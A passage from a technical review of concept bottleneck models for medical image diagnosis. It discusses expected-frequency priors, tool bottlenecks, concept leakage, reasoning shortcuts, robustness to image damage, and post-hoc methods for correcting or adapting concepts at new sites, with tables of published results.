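| PCP | 79.0 | 69.0 |
| PCP without frequency matching or the concentration term | 66.7 | 52.7 |
| Best vision-language model without training | 41.4 | 43.8 |

Frequency matching matters much more here than in the cancer models. Adding it to the version with neither term raised F1 by 10 points on blood cells and 13 on PH2.

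High concept scores are easier to get on blood cells than the table suggests, because a cell's type largely determines its attributes. A model could recognise the type, look up its usual attributes and get most of them right without examining them. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues do not compare PCP with such a lookup. On PH2, the average score for an atypical network in melanomas matched the expected 0.97, but F1 for that finding was only 61%.

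Errors like these made diagnosis much worse in one version. A CBM built on PCP's concepts scored an F1 of 45.2% on PH2, against 77.1% for a CBM trained on concept labels. V-IP, a method that checks the most informative findings one at a time and can skip the rest, scored 87.5% with PCP. The researchers attribute the CBM's low score to the small dataset and to noisy priors for two melanoma findings. On blood cells, the CBM using PCP's concepts scored less than a point below the one trained on concept labels.

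A language model supplied the expected frequencies for the other two datasets, of skin lesions and chest X-rays. The CBMs scored 77.7% and 82.7%, six to eight points below an ordinary network. Neither dataset had concept labels to check whether the concept scores measured the concepts they were named after.

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues did not test their method under distribution shift, and it has little protection against confounders because only the diagnosis connects the concepts to the training images. If all the melanoma images came from one hospital, the tint of that hospital's lamp would predict every melanoma finding as well as it predicted melanoma. Image-level annotations make this shortcut less accurate because they include exceptions, such as harmless moles with an atypical network. KnoBo avoids the problem by learning its concepts from other images and their reports.

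### Measuring findings with existing tools

The tool bottleneck of Liu and colleagues takes its findings from software that is not trained on the task. Five of its 12 tools turn the output of HoVer-Net, a program that finds and classifies cell nuclei, into maps of the nuclei's positions, outlines and types. The other seven are for skin lesions. They include a program that outlines the lesion, detectors for structures such as pigment networks and streaks, and hand-written colour rules for brown and for the black, blue-grey and white of melanoma. The colour rules run after a lighting correction, which is meant to keep their findings stable when the lamp changes.

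MedGemma reads a description of the task and the toolbox, looks at the image, and picks three tools. The system draws each tool's output as a map on the same grid as the image, stacks the maps and passes them to a small convolutional network, which makes the diagnosis. Blank maps filled with −1 stand in for the tools that MedGemma did not pick. During training, the system also disturbs the selection, keeping each tool with probability

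$$p = (1-\alpha)\,0.5 + \alpha s,$$

where $s$ is 1 for a selected tool and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.9$, a selected tool stays in 95% of the time and an unselected one gets in 5% of the time.

| Choice of tools | Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | Malignant or benign skin lesion, AUROC (%) | Melanocytic or other skin lesion, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma's choice, disturbed in training | 92.3 | 77.0 | 91.9 |
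| MedGemma's choice, undisturbed | 90.2 | 74.9 | 90.4 |
| Three tools at random | 91.7 | 76.1 | 92.0 |
| No tools (ordinary network) | 88.6 | 78.4 | 91.2 |

Random selection did almost as well as MedGemma's best version and better than its undisturbed choices. MedGemma's medical knowledge therefore adds very little, and any benefit comes from the tools. On Camelyon17, MedGemma picked the outlines of nuclei less often than their positions, although removing the outlines reduced performance the most.

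A control with the same tool outputs suggests that the bottleneck itself helps. Y-Net learned to reproduce the tools' maps as a side task, without having to base its diagnosis on them, and scored 88.2% on Camelyon17. The maps helped on that dataset only when the model had to diagnose from them. In KnoBo's X-ray tests, by contrast, training on concept labels without a bottleneck brought most of the gain.

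The tools help most when labelled images are scarce. With four labelled Camelyon17 images, the tool bottleneck was about 64% accurate, compared with 57% for the ordinary network, and it stayed ahead at every training size up to 300. When neither network was pretrained on everyday photographs, the gap on the main Camelyon17 test grew from 3.7 points to 14.1. But the count of four excludes the annotated nuclei used to train HoVer-Net, so the tools shift much of the labelling work elsewhere rather than remove it.

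In Camelyon17's standard split, the training images come from three hospitals and the test images come from a fifth, which has a distinctive stain. Liu and colleagues evaluated their models on both familiar and unseen hospitals, but published only one accuracy per model and did not specify which hospitals it covered. Both accuracies are needed to support their claim of better robustness to distribution shift.

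Fixed tools can't learn a hospital's stain as a shortcut, but a new stain or scanner can still change their measurements. *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios* (2025) tested radiomics features, which are formulas for the shape, brightness and texture of an outlined region. When both the scan settings and the outlines changed, F1 for one model that used all the features fell to 0.29. Models that used only features that stayed stable across scan settings kept F1 above 0.74 when the outlines were rotated. Developers could choose tools for a bottleneck similarly, by measuring the same tissue on several machines and keeping the tools whose measurements agree.

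## How a constrained model can still misread its concepts

A CBM can have a sound list of concepts, sensible weights and a correct rule for the diagnosis, and still fail because its concept scores do not measure what their names suggest. A score for "opacity" may also depend on which hospital took the X-ray. It may instead measure another property that happens to fit the training labels. Or the concept predictor may recognise opacities well in one hospital's images and badly in another's.

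### A score that contains the hospital of origin

Suppose a CBM has to distinguish Covid-19 from other viral pneumonia, and every patient in the training set has a lung opacity. Hospital A supplied all the Covid-19 images and hospital B all the others. The concept predictor correctly marks the opacity as present in every image, but because the scanners differ, its score is 0.9 for hospital A and 0.7 for hospital B. The finding can't separate the two diseases, since every patient has it. The score $s$ can:

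$$\text{log-odds of Covid-19} = 40\,(s - 0.8).$$

The model gives a 98% probability of Covid-19 at hospital A and 2% at hospital B. If the hospitals are swapped in the test data, every diagnosis is wrong.

This is leakage, and medical knowledge does not rule it out, because opacity is a valid concept, the concept predictor is 100% accurate, and the weight is positive, as a doctor might expect. A penalty on large weights would discourage a weight of 40, but KnoBo's penalty falls as a weight grows in the expected direction. Leakage also doesn't require large weights when the list of concepts is long. If each of 150 scores differed by only 0.02 between the hospitals, and all the weighted differences shifted the prediction the same way, weights of about 2.7 would have the same effect. Leakage may be one reason why KnoBo scored below 50% on two of its reversed X-ray tests.

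Researchers described the problem soon after the first CBM paper. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) gives an example in which a model has to tell odd digits from even ones using the concepts "4" and "5", in a dataset that contains neither digit. The correct answer for both concepts is always "no", yet the concept scores can still help to predict the label, presumably because some digits look more like a 4 or a 5 than others. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested CBMs on data whose concepts were designed to be unrelated to the label. Accuracy was high with the raw scores and fell to about 50% when the researchers rounded each score to yes or no.

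In a test on the knee X-rays, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* reduced the bottleneck to one of the ten findings and compared the CBM with a model that received the radiologists' actual rating of that finding. The jointly trained CBM had an error of 0.44 to 0.50 of a grade, depending on the finding, while the model given the true rating had an error of 0.59 to 0.80. The largest gap for a single finding was 0.44 against 0.80. An ordinary network with no bottleneck also had an error of 0.44, so the CBM's version of this "finding" had become an estimate of the whole grade.

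Training the concept predictor first, without the grades, as in a sequential CBM, removed most of this effect. The paper describes the sequential CBM as similar to the model with true ratings, but its error was equal or lower for all ten findings, by up to 0.09, so its scores probably still contained some information beyond the rating.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) attributes leakage partly to an insufficient list of concepts. If the diagnosis depends on something missing from the list, a label predictor trained on the concept scores becomes more accurate when any of those scores carries the missing information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) accordingly classifies leakage as a form of shortcut learning. Restricting a model to a few medically approved findings can therefore increase the accuracy it gains from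 leakage.

### Forcing scores to contain less

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, blame the training objective. It rewards each score for predicting its concept but has no penalty for containing anything else. They propose an extra penalty, which for a yes-or-no concept is proportional to

$$(z_j - m_j)^2, \qquad m_j = 3 \text{ if the finding is present, } -3 \text{ if it is absent,}$$

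where $z_j$ is the score before conversion to a probability. The penalty pulls all images with the finding towards the same score, which would bring the two hospitals in the opacity example together. Training also adds random noise to the scores, so small differences between them become less useful.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images off the concept list. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about those properties the concept layer removed, beyond what the true concepts alone would remove. It also shows task accuracy, with and without the strictest penalty.

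| Dataset | Leakage, CBM (%) | Leakage, strict penalty (%) | Accuracy, CBM (%) | Accuracy, strict penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 3D scenes (Shapes3D) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |

In the 3D scenes, the model had to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape. The ordinary CBM was always right, but its accuracy fell by about 70 points when its scores could contain only the concepts. The ordinary CBM's scores also removed a fifth of the uncertainty about orientation, which is irrelevant to the task. But on the everyday photographs, even the strictest penalty removed very little leakage. Medical images are probably closer to those photographs than to the 3D scenes. None of these tests involved distribution shift.

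Removing leakage can reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, as medical lists usually are. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that not all leakage is undesirable. Some CBMs are designed to let image information bypass the concepts. One of these, the concept embedding model (CEM), represents each concept by a vector that varies from image to image. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues gave models only a quarter of the bird attributes. The CEM identified the correct species for 74.4% of the birds, compared with 56.5% for a plain CBM.

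The extra information harms accuracy when the images change. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turned scattered pixels black or white and then corrected the concepts by hand. After they corrected every concept, a plain CBM was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because each correction replaces a score with a fixed value and no other information from the image reaches the label predictor. The CEM's vectors still contained information from the noisy image, so it stayed well below its accuracy on clean images. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

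Their own model, MixCEM, reduces the extra information when the concept predictor is unsure. For a finding that is present, it uses the vector

$$\bar{c}_j + \big(1 - H(\hat{p}_j)\big)\,r_j(x),$$

where $\bar{c}_j$ is the same for all images, $r_j(x)$ depends on the image, and $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probability in bits. At a probability of 0.5 the entropy is 1 and the image-specific part vanishes. At 0.99 the entropy is 0.08 and 92% of that part remains. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the usual concepts, corrections left MixCEM up to 48 points more accurate than the CEM. But noise in 5% of the pixels still cut its accuracy on the reduced bird task from 74.5% to 29.7% before any corrections. Its safeguard also depends on the concept predictor being unsure when the image is unusual, and a predictor that has learned a hospital's tint as a sign of disease may be confidently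 wrong.

Leakage can make a model less accurate when its concept scores are corrected. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) describes a task of sorting cartoon robots into two types by their body parts. A label-free CBM with concept labels from CLIP was 71.9% accurate, but accuracy fell to 53.6% when the researchers replaced all its concept scores with the correct answers. They then rounded the model's own scores to yes or no. This left its answer for each concept unchanged, but accuracy fell by a similar amount because the model had been relying on the exact values of the scores.

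### Concepts that fit the rule but mean something else

Rounding the scores would not help if the concepts had the wrong meaning. Suppose a model has to recognise one-sided lung disease by scoring two concepts, "left lung opaque" and "right lung opaque". The developers give it the correct, fixed rule that the disease is one-sided if exactly one lung is opaque. The training set includes patients with two clear lungs, two opaque lungs, or an opaque left lung only.

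| True state: left, right | Correct label | Model's scores: left, right | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, clear | Not one-sided | 0, 0 | Not one-sided |
| Opaque, opaque | Not one-sided | 0, 0 | Not one-sided |
| Opaque, clear | One-sided | 1, 0 | One-sided |
| Clear, opaque (not in training) | One-sided | 0, 0 | Not one-sided |

This model's "left lung opaque" score measures whether the left lung is whiter than the right, and its score for the right lung is always 0. The model satisfies the rule and labels every training image correctly, but it misses every new patient with an opaque right lung.

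Each of the three training patterns can receive either of the two pairs of scores that give the correct label, and the missing pattern can receive any of the four pairs. That makes $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 = 32$ possible solutions, of which 31 are wrong. If each score can depend only on its own lung, just one wrong solution remains, in which the model scores every clear lung as opaque and every opaque lung as clear. Annotating a single lung would rule out that solution.

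A model can predict the right label while misreading the concepts. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, call such solutions reasoning shortcuts. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, they counted 64 shortcuts when the model is given the rule and about 100,000 when it also has to learn the rule. Giving the model the rule therefore removes most shortcuts but does not make the concepts reliable. With all ten digits and the correct rule built in, one model had an F1 of 0.99 for the label and 0.43 for the digits. When the task was to give the sum itself, which allows no shortcuts, the same model had an F1 of 0.99 for the digits. A detailed label therefore constrains the concepts more than a yes-or-no label does, and many medical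 datasets have only yes-or-no labels.

Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that, under four conditions, any model that fits the data as well as possible learns the intended concepts, up to their order and a one-to-one relabelling of their values. The image must determine every concept unambiguously, and the concepts must determine the label with certainty. Spreading probability over several combinations of concepts must not make the label predictor more confident. The number of possible shortcuts, given the combinations in the training data, must be zero. Medical images rarely meet the first two conditions, since radiologists disagree about findings and the same findings can occur in different diseases.

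To test a CBM under distribution shift, the researchers trained it on all pairs of digits except those with an even digit followed by an odd one, then evaluated it on the missing pairs. They added supervision from the true digits and from examples that taught the label predictor the correct label for given digits.

| Supervision besides the labels | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, missing pairs |
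|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Correct labels for given digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True digits in the images | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Knowledge about how concepts relate to labels made no difference by itself, but it helped a great deal once the concept predictor also had the correct digits to learn from. This is a toy task, but it is some of the clearest evidence that a prior on the label predictor needs grounded concepts to work.

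### Correct formulas and impossible volumes

The heart model of Han and Kim has a similar problem, even though its formula is exact and its two concepts are all the formula needs:

$$\text{ejection fraction} = 100 \times \frac{V_{\text{largest}} - V_{\text{smallest}}}{V_{\text{largest}}}.$$

The ejection fraction stays the same if both volumes shrink by the same factor. When the model was trained on the ejection fraction alone, it estimated the largest volume at between 1.6 and 2.0 millilitres for every patient in the test set, although the true average was about 92 millilitres.

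Leakage can't explain this, because the formula uses no other information. The largest volume came before the smallest in 97.7% of the videos, as it should, so the model was not using the wrong moments of the heartbeat either. An earlier version had an extra loss that compared the predicted and true ratios of the two volumes, but Han and Kim then found that it was algebraically the same as the loss on the ejection fraction. The normalised concept error had been low throughout training, so the model would have passed the usual check of concept accuracy even though its volumes were meaningless.

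Bortolotti and colleagues would accept that a concept keeps its intended meaning after a one-to-one change of scale, but a cardiologist who uses the volume to judge whether a heart is enlarged could not. Supervision in millilitres fixed much of the problem, but the predicted volumes still varied only about half as much as the real ones. It also raised the average error in ejection fraction from 6.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

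### Findings read from the wrong place

In the lung example, limiting each score to its own lung removed almost all the shortcuts. Ordinary concept predictors have no such limit. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the concept scores change when parts of each image are covered.

| Model and images | Average change, named part covered | Average change, unrelated part covered |
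|---|---|---|
| CBM, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CBM, everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |

Covering a bird's tail hardly affected the score for tail colour. The network could infer the colour from the head and body, because the same combinations of colours recur in each species. The bird labels encourage this because they are the same for every bird of a species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* had already reported that maps of the influential pixels for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, but it also expressed doubt that such maps were reliable. Covering parts of the image tests this more directly.

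The bird result seems to depend on these correlations. In simple pictures of triangles and squares, where knowing one shape didn't help predict the others, covering a shape changed that shape's score by 0.50, while covering a different shape changed it by 0.05. Even there, the researchers could completely change a score by altering the rest of the picture to mislead the network. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made scores depend less on unrelated concepts.

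Findings in medical images also occur together, and signs of treatment can appear alongside them. A concept predictor could learn to identify a collapsed lung from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. This shortcut would work on patients who already have a drain and fail on new arrivals, who most need the diagnosis. The label predictor's weight for the finding would still be medically correct in both groups.

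### Concepts that change with the image quality

A concept predictor can also learn the right meaning and lose it when image quality drops. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tested three CBMs that use the same CLIP image encoder. The label-free and post-hoc CBMs score phrases, while DCBM scores visual concepts formed from groups of similar image fragments. They added ten types of damage to the images, including blur, fog, noise and dead pixels, at five levels of severity. The images were natural photographs from the general collection ImageNet and a bird dataset, and none were medical.

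| Model and images | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, harshest level (%) | Images whose top concept changed (%) | Gain from stable concepts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 70 | 27 | 91 | 1.3 |
| Label-free CBM, ImageNet | 75 | 35 | 83 | 1.1 |
| Post-hoc CBM, ImageNet | 72 | 32 | 82 | 0.7 |
| DCBM, birds | 76 | 16 | 100 | 9.5 |
| Label-free CBM, birds | 75 | 23 | 94 | 3.2 |
| Post-hoc CBM, birds | 78 | 29 | 89 | 1.8 |

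These are averages over the ten types of damage. Gaussian noise, the worst type, lowered accuracy by up to 66 points on ImageNet and 73 on birds.

At the highest severity, the encoder's descriptions of an ImageNet picture and its clean version had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the description is largely preserved and that the damage appears mainly in the concept scores. That reading is generous, because a cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of about 44 degrees. Their comparison with a plain linear classifier on the same image features also suggests that the encoder contributes more to the damage than they imply. At middle severity, the linear classifier lost 23 points on ImageNet and the CBMs lost 22 to 25, so the concept layer added almost nothing to the loss. On birds, the linear classifier lost 22 points and the CBMs lost 27 to 41, which is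 better evidence of a weakness in the concept layer.

Part of DCBM's weakness comes from how it scales its concept scores. The scores are almost equal across its 2,048 ImageNet concepts, so the model divides each one by its normal variation, which is very small. In one damaged photograph of a cockatoo, the top concept's score fell from 0.00066 to 0.00058. Scaling turned this into a fall from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model classified the bird as an egret.

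The change in top concept may overstate the problem for medical models. Many of the 4,589 phrases in the bank have similar meanings, and replacing one with a near-synonym may not change the explanation much. A list of 11 radiological findings has fewer near-synonyms, but a change in the top finding would be more serious.

To find stable concepts, Zhang and colleagues compared each concept's score on clean and damaged versions of the same training images. They removed the concepts whose scores changed most and retrained the label predictor on clean images. The last column of the table gives the resulting gain at middle severity. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.5 points, except for the post-hoc CBM on birds, where it fell by 1.6. Random subsets of the same size never beat the full list. Selecting concepts by stability also worked when the researchers left one type of damage out of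 the stability measurement, so a developer may not need to predict exactly what damage will occur.

Removing unstable concepts could be risky in medicine. DCBM's stable concepts were mostly whole objects, and its unstable ones were small, thin fragments. The fine lines around a breast tumour are also small and thin, but they are strong evidence of cancer. A stability filter might discard them and keep a less informative finding, such as the overall size of the mass. A doctor would need to review the unstable concepts before anyone removed them.

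### Which priors protect against which failures

The table is based on these results and on how each kind of prior works. Many entries are inferences, because few experiments have measured both concept errors and diagnostic errors under a real change of hospital.

| Knowledge prior | Leakage | Wrong meaning or wrong place | Failed recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of concepts | No protection, and gaps encourage it | No protection | Helps if the findings stay recognisable |
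| Permitted links between findings and diagnoses | Limits which scores each diagnosis can exploit | Little protection | No protection |
| Signs or importance of weights | Can make leakage harder to exploit | No protection | Can reduce reliance on a fragile finding |
| Exact rule or formula | Protects only if the scores cannot carry extra information | Rules out some wrong meanings | No protection |
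| Expected frequencies | No protection | Rules out some wrong meanings | No protection without data from the new setting |
| Concept predictors trained on outside images | Some protection | Protects against shortcuts in the task's labels, but not in the outside data | Depends on how varied the outside images are |
| Measuring tools | Some protection | Strong protection if the tool measures the right structure | New equipment can change the measurement |

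In the lung example, checking against expected frequencies would catch some faulty models but not all. Suppose half the patients without one-sided disease have two opaque lungs and the other half have two clear ones. Each lung should then be opaque in 50% of this group, but the faulty model gives 0%, so the check would expose it. A different faulty model could mark this group's clear lungs as opaque and its opaque lungs as clear. It would pass the check because it matches the expected 50%, and it would still give every training patient the correct label.

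A parameter prior can hide a failure to recognise a concept. In the robot task, having knees counts against one of the two types, but the concept predictor recognised knees no better than chance. Skirzyński and colleagues added a plausible but wrong constraint that kept the weight for knees from being negative, and the weight became zero. The model became more accurate because it stopped using an unreliable score. But when a person then corrected all the concepts, accuracy rose by only one or two points, compared with about eight without the constraint. A developer who checked only the uncorrected accuracy would have kept the wrong constraint.

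The level of detail in a concept list matters too. The robots had ten foot shapes, five pointed and five flat, and only six of the ten appeared in training. One list had a single concept for pointed feet, and another named the six familiar shapes separately. After a person corrected every concept by hand, the CBM with the general concept was 91% accurate on robots with unfamiliar feet, while the CBM with the six specific shapes was 77% accurate because its list had no concept for the shapes the person saw.

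## Correcting the concepts after training

Experts can also correct a model after training, when they find an unwanted concept in its weights or its accuracy falls at a new hospital. The simplest correction is to delete the unwanted concept. Developers can also retrain the model on reweighted data, rescale its concept scores or refit it to images from the new hospital.

### Deleting an unwanted concept

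In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) tested deletion on MetaShift, a collection of everyday photographs grouped by the objects that appear together. In one of their ten tests, a model had to tell beds from aeroplanes, cars, cows and keyboards. Every bed appeared with a cat in the training photographs and with a dog in the test photographs. The researchers set the weight of "cat" for the class "bed" to zero. In a second version, they also increased the other positive weights for "bed" to make up for the lost one. The table gives accuracy (%) on the class whose surroundings changed.

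| Version | Average of ten tests | Beds, cats to dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 65.6 | 68 |
| Concept deleted | 68.6 | 70 |
| Concept deleted, other weights enlarged | 75.0 | 72 |
| Fine-tuned on images like the test images | 85.9 | 94 |

For beds, deletion corrected only one of the 50 test photographs. The average gain from deletion alone may be smaller than the table shows, because the ten individual results average 67.7%, not the printed 68.6%. Three of the ten results fell after deletion.

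People can find concepts to delete without knowing the confounder. In a second experiment, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers looked at the ten concepts with the largest weights for the affected class and removed any that seemed out of place. They took about 34 seconds per model and raised accuracy from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy to 60.4%.

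*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* repeated six of the MetaShift tests in 2026 and reported much worse results for the linear model. Each model used about ten concepts per class. The Hoeffding model replaces each concept's weight with a curve, so a concept's effect doesn't have to be proportional to its score.

| Model | All five classes, before → after (%) | Beds, before → after (%) |
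|---|---|---|
| Linear | 90.6 → 76.4 | 78 → 0 |
| Hoeffding | 91.2 → 91.2 | 87 → 82 |

The paper concludes that the linear model had relied entirely on cats to recognise beds. That is hard to square with its 78% accuracy before deletion, because the test beds had dogs on them. A more likely explanation is that deletion took a similar amount off the "bed" total in every photograph. Vision-language models give almost any image some similarity to "cat", typically between 0.1 and 0.3 for CLIP. Suppose that

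$$\text{bed total} = 20\,c_{\text{cat}} + 12\,c_{\text{pillow}} - 3.$$

A photo of a bed with a dog might score 0.20 for "cat" and 0.25 for "pillow", giving "bed" a total of 4. If the next-best class has a total of 2, the model correctly answers "bed". Without the cat term, the total for "bed" falls to 0 and the model gets it wrong. The same happens to nearly every bed, because the intercept of −3 was fitted with the cat term included. Increasing the pillow weight from 12 to 32, as in the second version of the 2022 test, raises the total to 5.

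The Hoeffding model largely avoids this problem because each concept's curve starts at zero at its lowest training score and tends to stay flat until the concept appears. Deleting "cat" therefore treats the cat as absent, which has little effect on the prediction for a bed with no cat on it.

Deleting a concept works only if the confounder is a separate concept on the list. For example, a developer could remove KnoBo's question about whether a skin lesion is on the face. But if the score for "opacity" also depends on the scanner, deleting that concept removes a valid finding along with the confounder.

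### Retraining after a deletion

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives two reasons why deleting a concept may fail. The remaining concepts can carry some of the same information, as "lake" does after "sea" is deleted. The model may also have relied so heavily on the deleted concept that it never learned to use better ones.

Ordinary retraining on the same images may bring the confounder back. When Enouen and Galhotra deleted background concepts from a model trained on Waterbirds and retrained it, "bamboo" became one of its five strongest concepts for land birds. Their method, CBDebug, therefore uses the deleted concepts to change the training data:

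1. It records the deleted concepts' scores for every training image.
2. It gives more weight to images in which those scores do not fit the usual pattern for the label.
3. It blends pictures of the deleted concepts into images that do fit the pattern, and keeps their labels. A water bird on a lake might get some bamboo.
4. It retrains the model on the altered, weighted images.

To find the weights, CBDebug shuffles the labels among the images, which breaks any link between label and background. It then trains a classifier to tell real pairs of label and concept scores from shuffled ones. If $\eta$ is the estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the image's weight is

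$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Suppose half the birds are water birds, and 95% of each kind appear on their usual background. Water birds on water make up 47.5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each has a weight of about 0.53. Water birds on land make up 2.5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so each has a weight of 10, which is 19 times as large.

Exceptions can be given more weight only if there are some. There were none in KnoBo's tests, so only the blended images could have helped there.

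Enouen and Galhotra tested the method on a post-hoc CBM without the residual path. Six people chose the concepts to delete for Waterbirds and MetaShift, and a language model chose them for datasets of celebrity faces and skin lesions. The first three columns give each model's accuracy (%) on the combination of class and confounder where its accuracy was lowest.

| Version | Waterbirds | MetaShift | Faces | Skin lesions, AUROC (%) |
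|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 | 84.5 | 8.7 | 39.3 |
| Deletion only | 13.9 | 73.9 | 6.5 | 41.7 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 33.2 | 84.4 | 22.2 | 37.7 |
| Reweighting without blending | 55.6 | 87.3 | 53.3 | 52.6 |
| CBDebug | 51.9 | 89.3 | 51.3 | 58.0 |

Reweighting accounts for most of the improvement, and on two of the four datasets it did better without the blended images. The results vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 16 points for CBDebug on Waterbirds.

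The skin-lesion result matters most for medicine, but it is the least convincing. The original model did worse than guessing, and CBDebug did only a little better, with a standard deviation of almost 12 points over three runs. A dermatologist might have chosen better concepts to delete than the language model did.

Deletion alone did less harm to a model with more concepts. PIP-Net uses 100 to 200 typical image patches as its concepts, and its accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group rose from 71.9% to 74.4% after deletion and to 79.4% with CBDebug. The post-hoc CBM had 10 to 30 concepts, so each deletion removed a larger share of its evidence. Medical bottlenecks with 11 or 22 findings are closer in size to the post-hoc CBM.

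CBDebug also treats a concept as either valid or invalid for the whole task, so it can't mark a concept as valid for one diagnosis and invalid for another. An enlarged heart, for example, is good evidence of cardiac failure but could be a confounder for pneumonia.

### Adjusting a model at a new site

Deletion assumes that someone can spot the unwanted concept in the model's weights. A new stain or camera can spoil a perfectly valid concept, and nobody may know which one until images arrive from the new site. The method of He and colleagues looks for such concepts using a few labelled images and no retraining:

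1. Before the model leaves its original site, the developers store the mean and standard deviation of each concept's score for each class.
2. At the new site, they run the model on four or eight labelled images per class.
3. They flag a concept for a class if its new scores, taken together with the old mean, vary clearly more than the old scores did. The threshold is 1.1 times the old standard deviation for blood cells and 1.4 times for skin disease.
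4. If a concept is flagged for more than half the classes, they treat it as misfiring and multiply its score by zero.
5. If a concept is flagged for fewer classes but was usually present in one of them at the original site, they treat it as useful but too weak and double its score.

Cytoplasm is mostly blue in the Barcelona blood-cell images but pink in RaabinWBC, so a score for its colour may no longer be very informative.

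The label predictor is linear, so doubling a concept's score has the same effect as doubling its weights. The method therefore changes how much the model relies on each concept, but not how well it recognises them. It also applies the same changes to every image, including images of classes for which a concept was working normally.

He and colleagues tested the method on the same shifts as Pang and colleagues. The table gives F1 (%) for two image networks. The adjustment used four labelled images per class, while fine-tuning used eight per class for skin and four for blood cells.

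| Network and new dataset | No change | Adjusted | Fine-tuned | Original site after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, skin (DDI) | 58.7 | 60.5 | 56.6 | 75.3 → 57.1 |
| ResNet34, skin (DDI) | 59.1 | 60.1 | 60.2 | 77.7 → 68.6 |
| VGG16, SciRep | 70.9 | 71.5 | 75.6 | 99.6 → 97.0 |
| ResNet34, SciRep | 69.3 | 71.7 | 85.9 | 99.7 → 89.9 |
| VGG16, RaabinWBC | 50.1 | 51.6 | 78.3 | 99.6 → 97.1 |
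| ResNet34, RaabinWBC | 27.1 | 35.9 | 72.6 | 99.7 → 61.0 |

At the old site, the adjusted models' F1 stayed within a point of its original value. The paper describes the gains at the new site as comparable to those from fine-tuning, which is fair for skin disease but not for blood cells. On RaabinWBC, fine-tuning on 20 images raised F1 by 28 and 45 points, while the adjustment raised it by 1.5 and 9.

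The loss at the original site may not matter much, since a hospital can fine-tune its own copy of the model and leave the original unchanged. A stronger objection is that fine-tuning used only diagnosis labels, so the concept scores may no longer match the concepts. He and colleagues mention this risk but do not report concept accuracy after fine-tuning. They also don't explain how they chose the two thresholds, which a new hospital would have to set for itself.

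CONDA, a method by Choi and colleagues, uses no labels from the new site. It predicts the label of each new image using two classifiers that work on the same image features without concepts, and keeps the more confident prediction. It then adapts the CBM to these predicted labels in three steps.

The first step changes how the model computes its concept scores, so that images with the same guessed label score much as that class did in the training data. For each image, it minimises

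$$\log \frac{D_{\text{guessed}}}{D_{\text{others}}},$$

where $D_{\text{guessed}}$ is the distance from the image's concept scores to the typical scores of its guessed class, and $D_{\text{others}}$ is the average distance to the other classes. The second step refits the label predictor to the guessed labels. The third adds a few new concepts, usually five, which the method learns from the new images and names afterwards.

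The results depend on the quality of the guesses. For the CBM with a general-purpose concept bank, average accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 32.0% to 60.7%, but it would have reached 95.4% with the true labels in place of the guesses. On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, the same CBM improved from 89.7% to 91.2%, while the CBM that had searched for its own concepts fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. One of the two classifiers that supplied the guesses scored 93.7% on those slides, higher than any of the three CBMs after adaptation. When the researchers added heavy noise to a MetaShift test with cats and dogs, the first two steps lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%.

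Even successful adaptation can replace one shortcut with another. In the Waterbirds test images, water birds always appear on land, and after adaptation the land concepts began to count in favour of "waterbird". Choi and colleagues present this as the model adjusting to its new setting. Three of the five new concepts did describe birds (feathers, wings and beak), but an expert would have wanted the land concepts to have no weight. The adapted weights would be wrong again if the backgrounds changed back.

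The first step could also make the scores for medical concepts less accurate, because it pulls each image's scores towards the typical profile of its guessed class without using concept labels to check them. If the guess is "melanoma", the score for "atypical pigment network" tends to rise whether or not the network is atypical.

### Learning from corrected mistakes

*Beyond Explanation* uses a model's wrong diagnoses to improve its label predictor. The main test uses ovarian ultrasound images from the Mayo Clinic and 34 concepts, such as solid components and fluid in the abdomen. The researchers drew the concepts from clinical records and finalized the list with experts' help.

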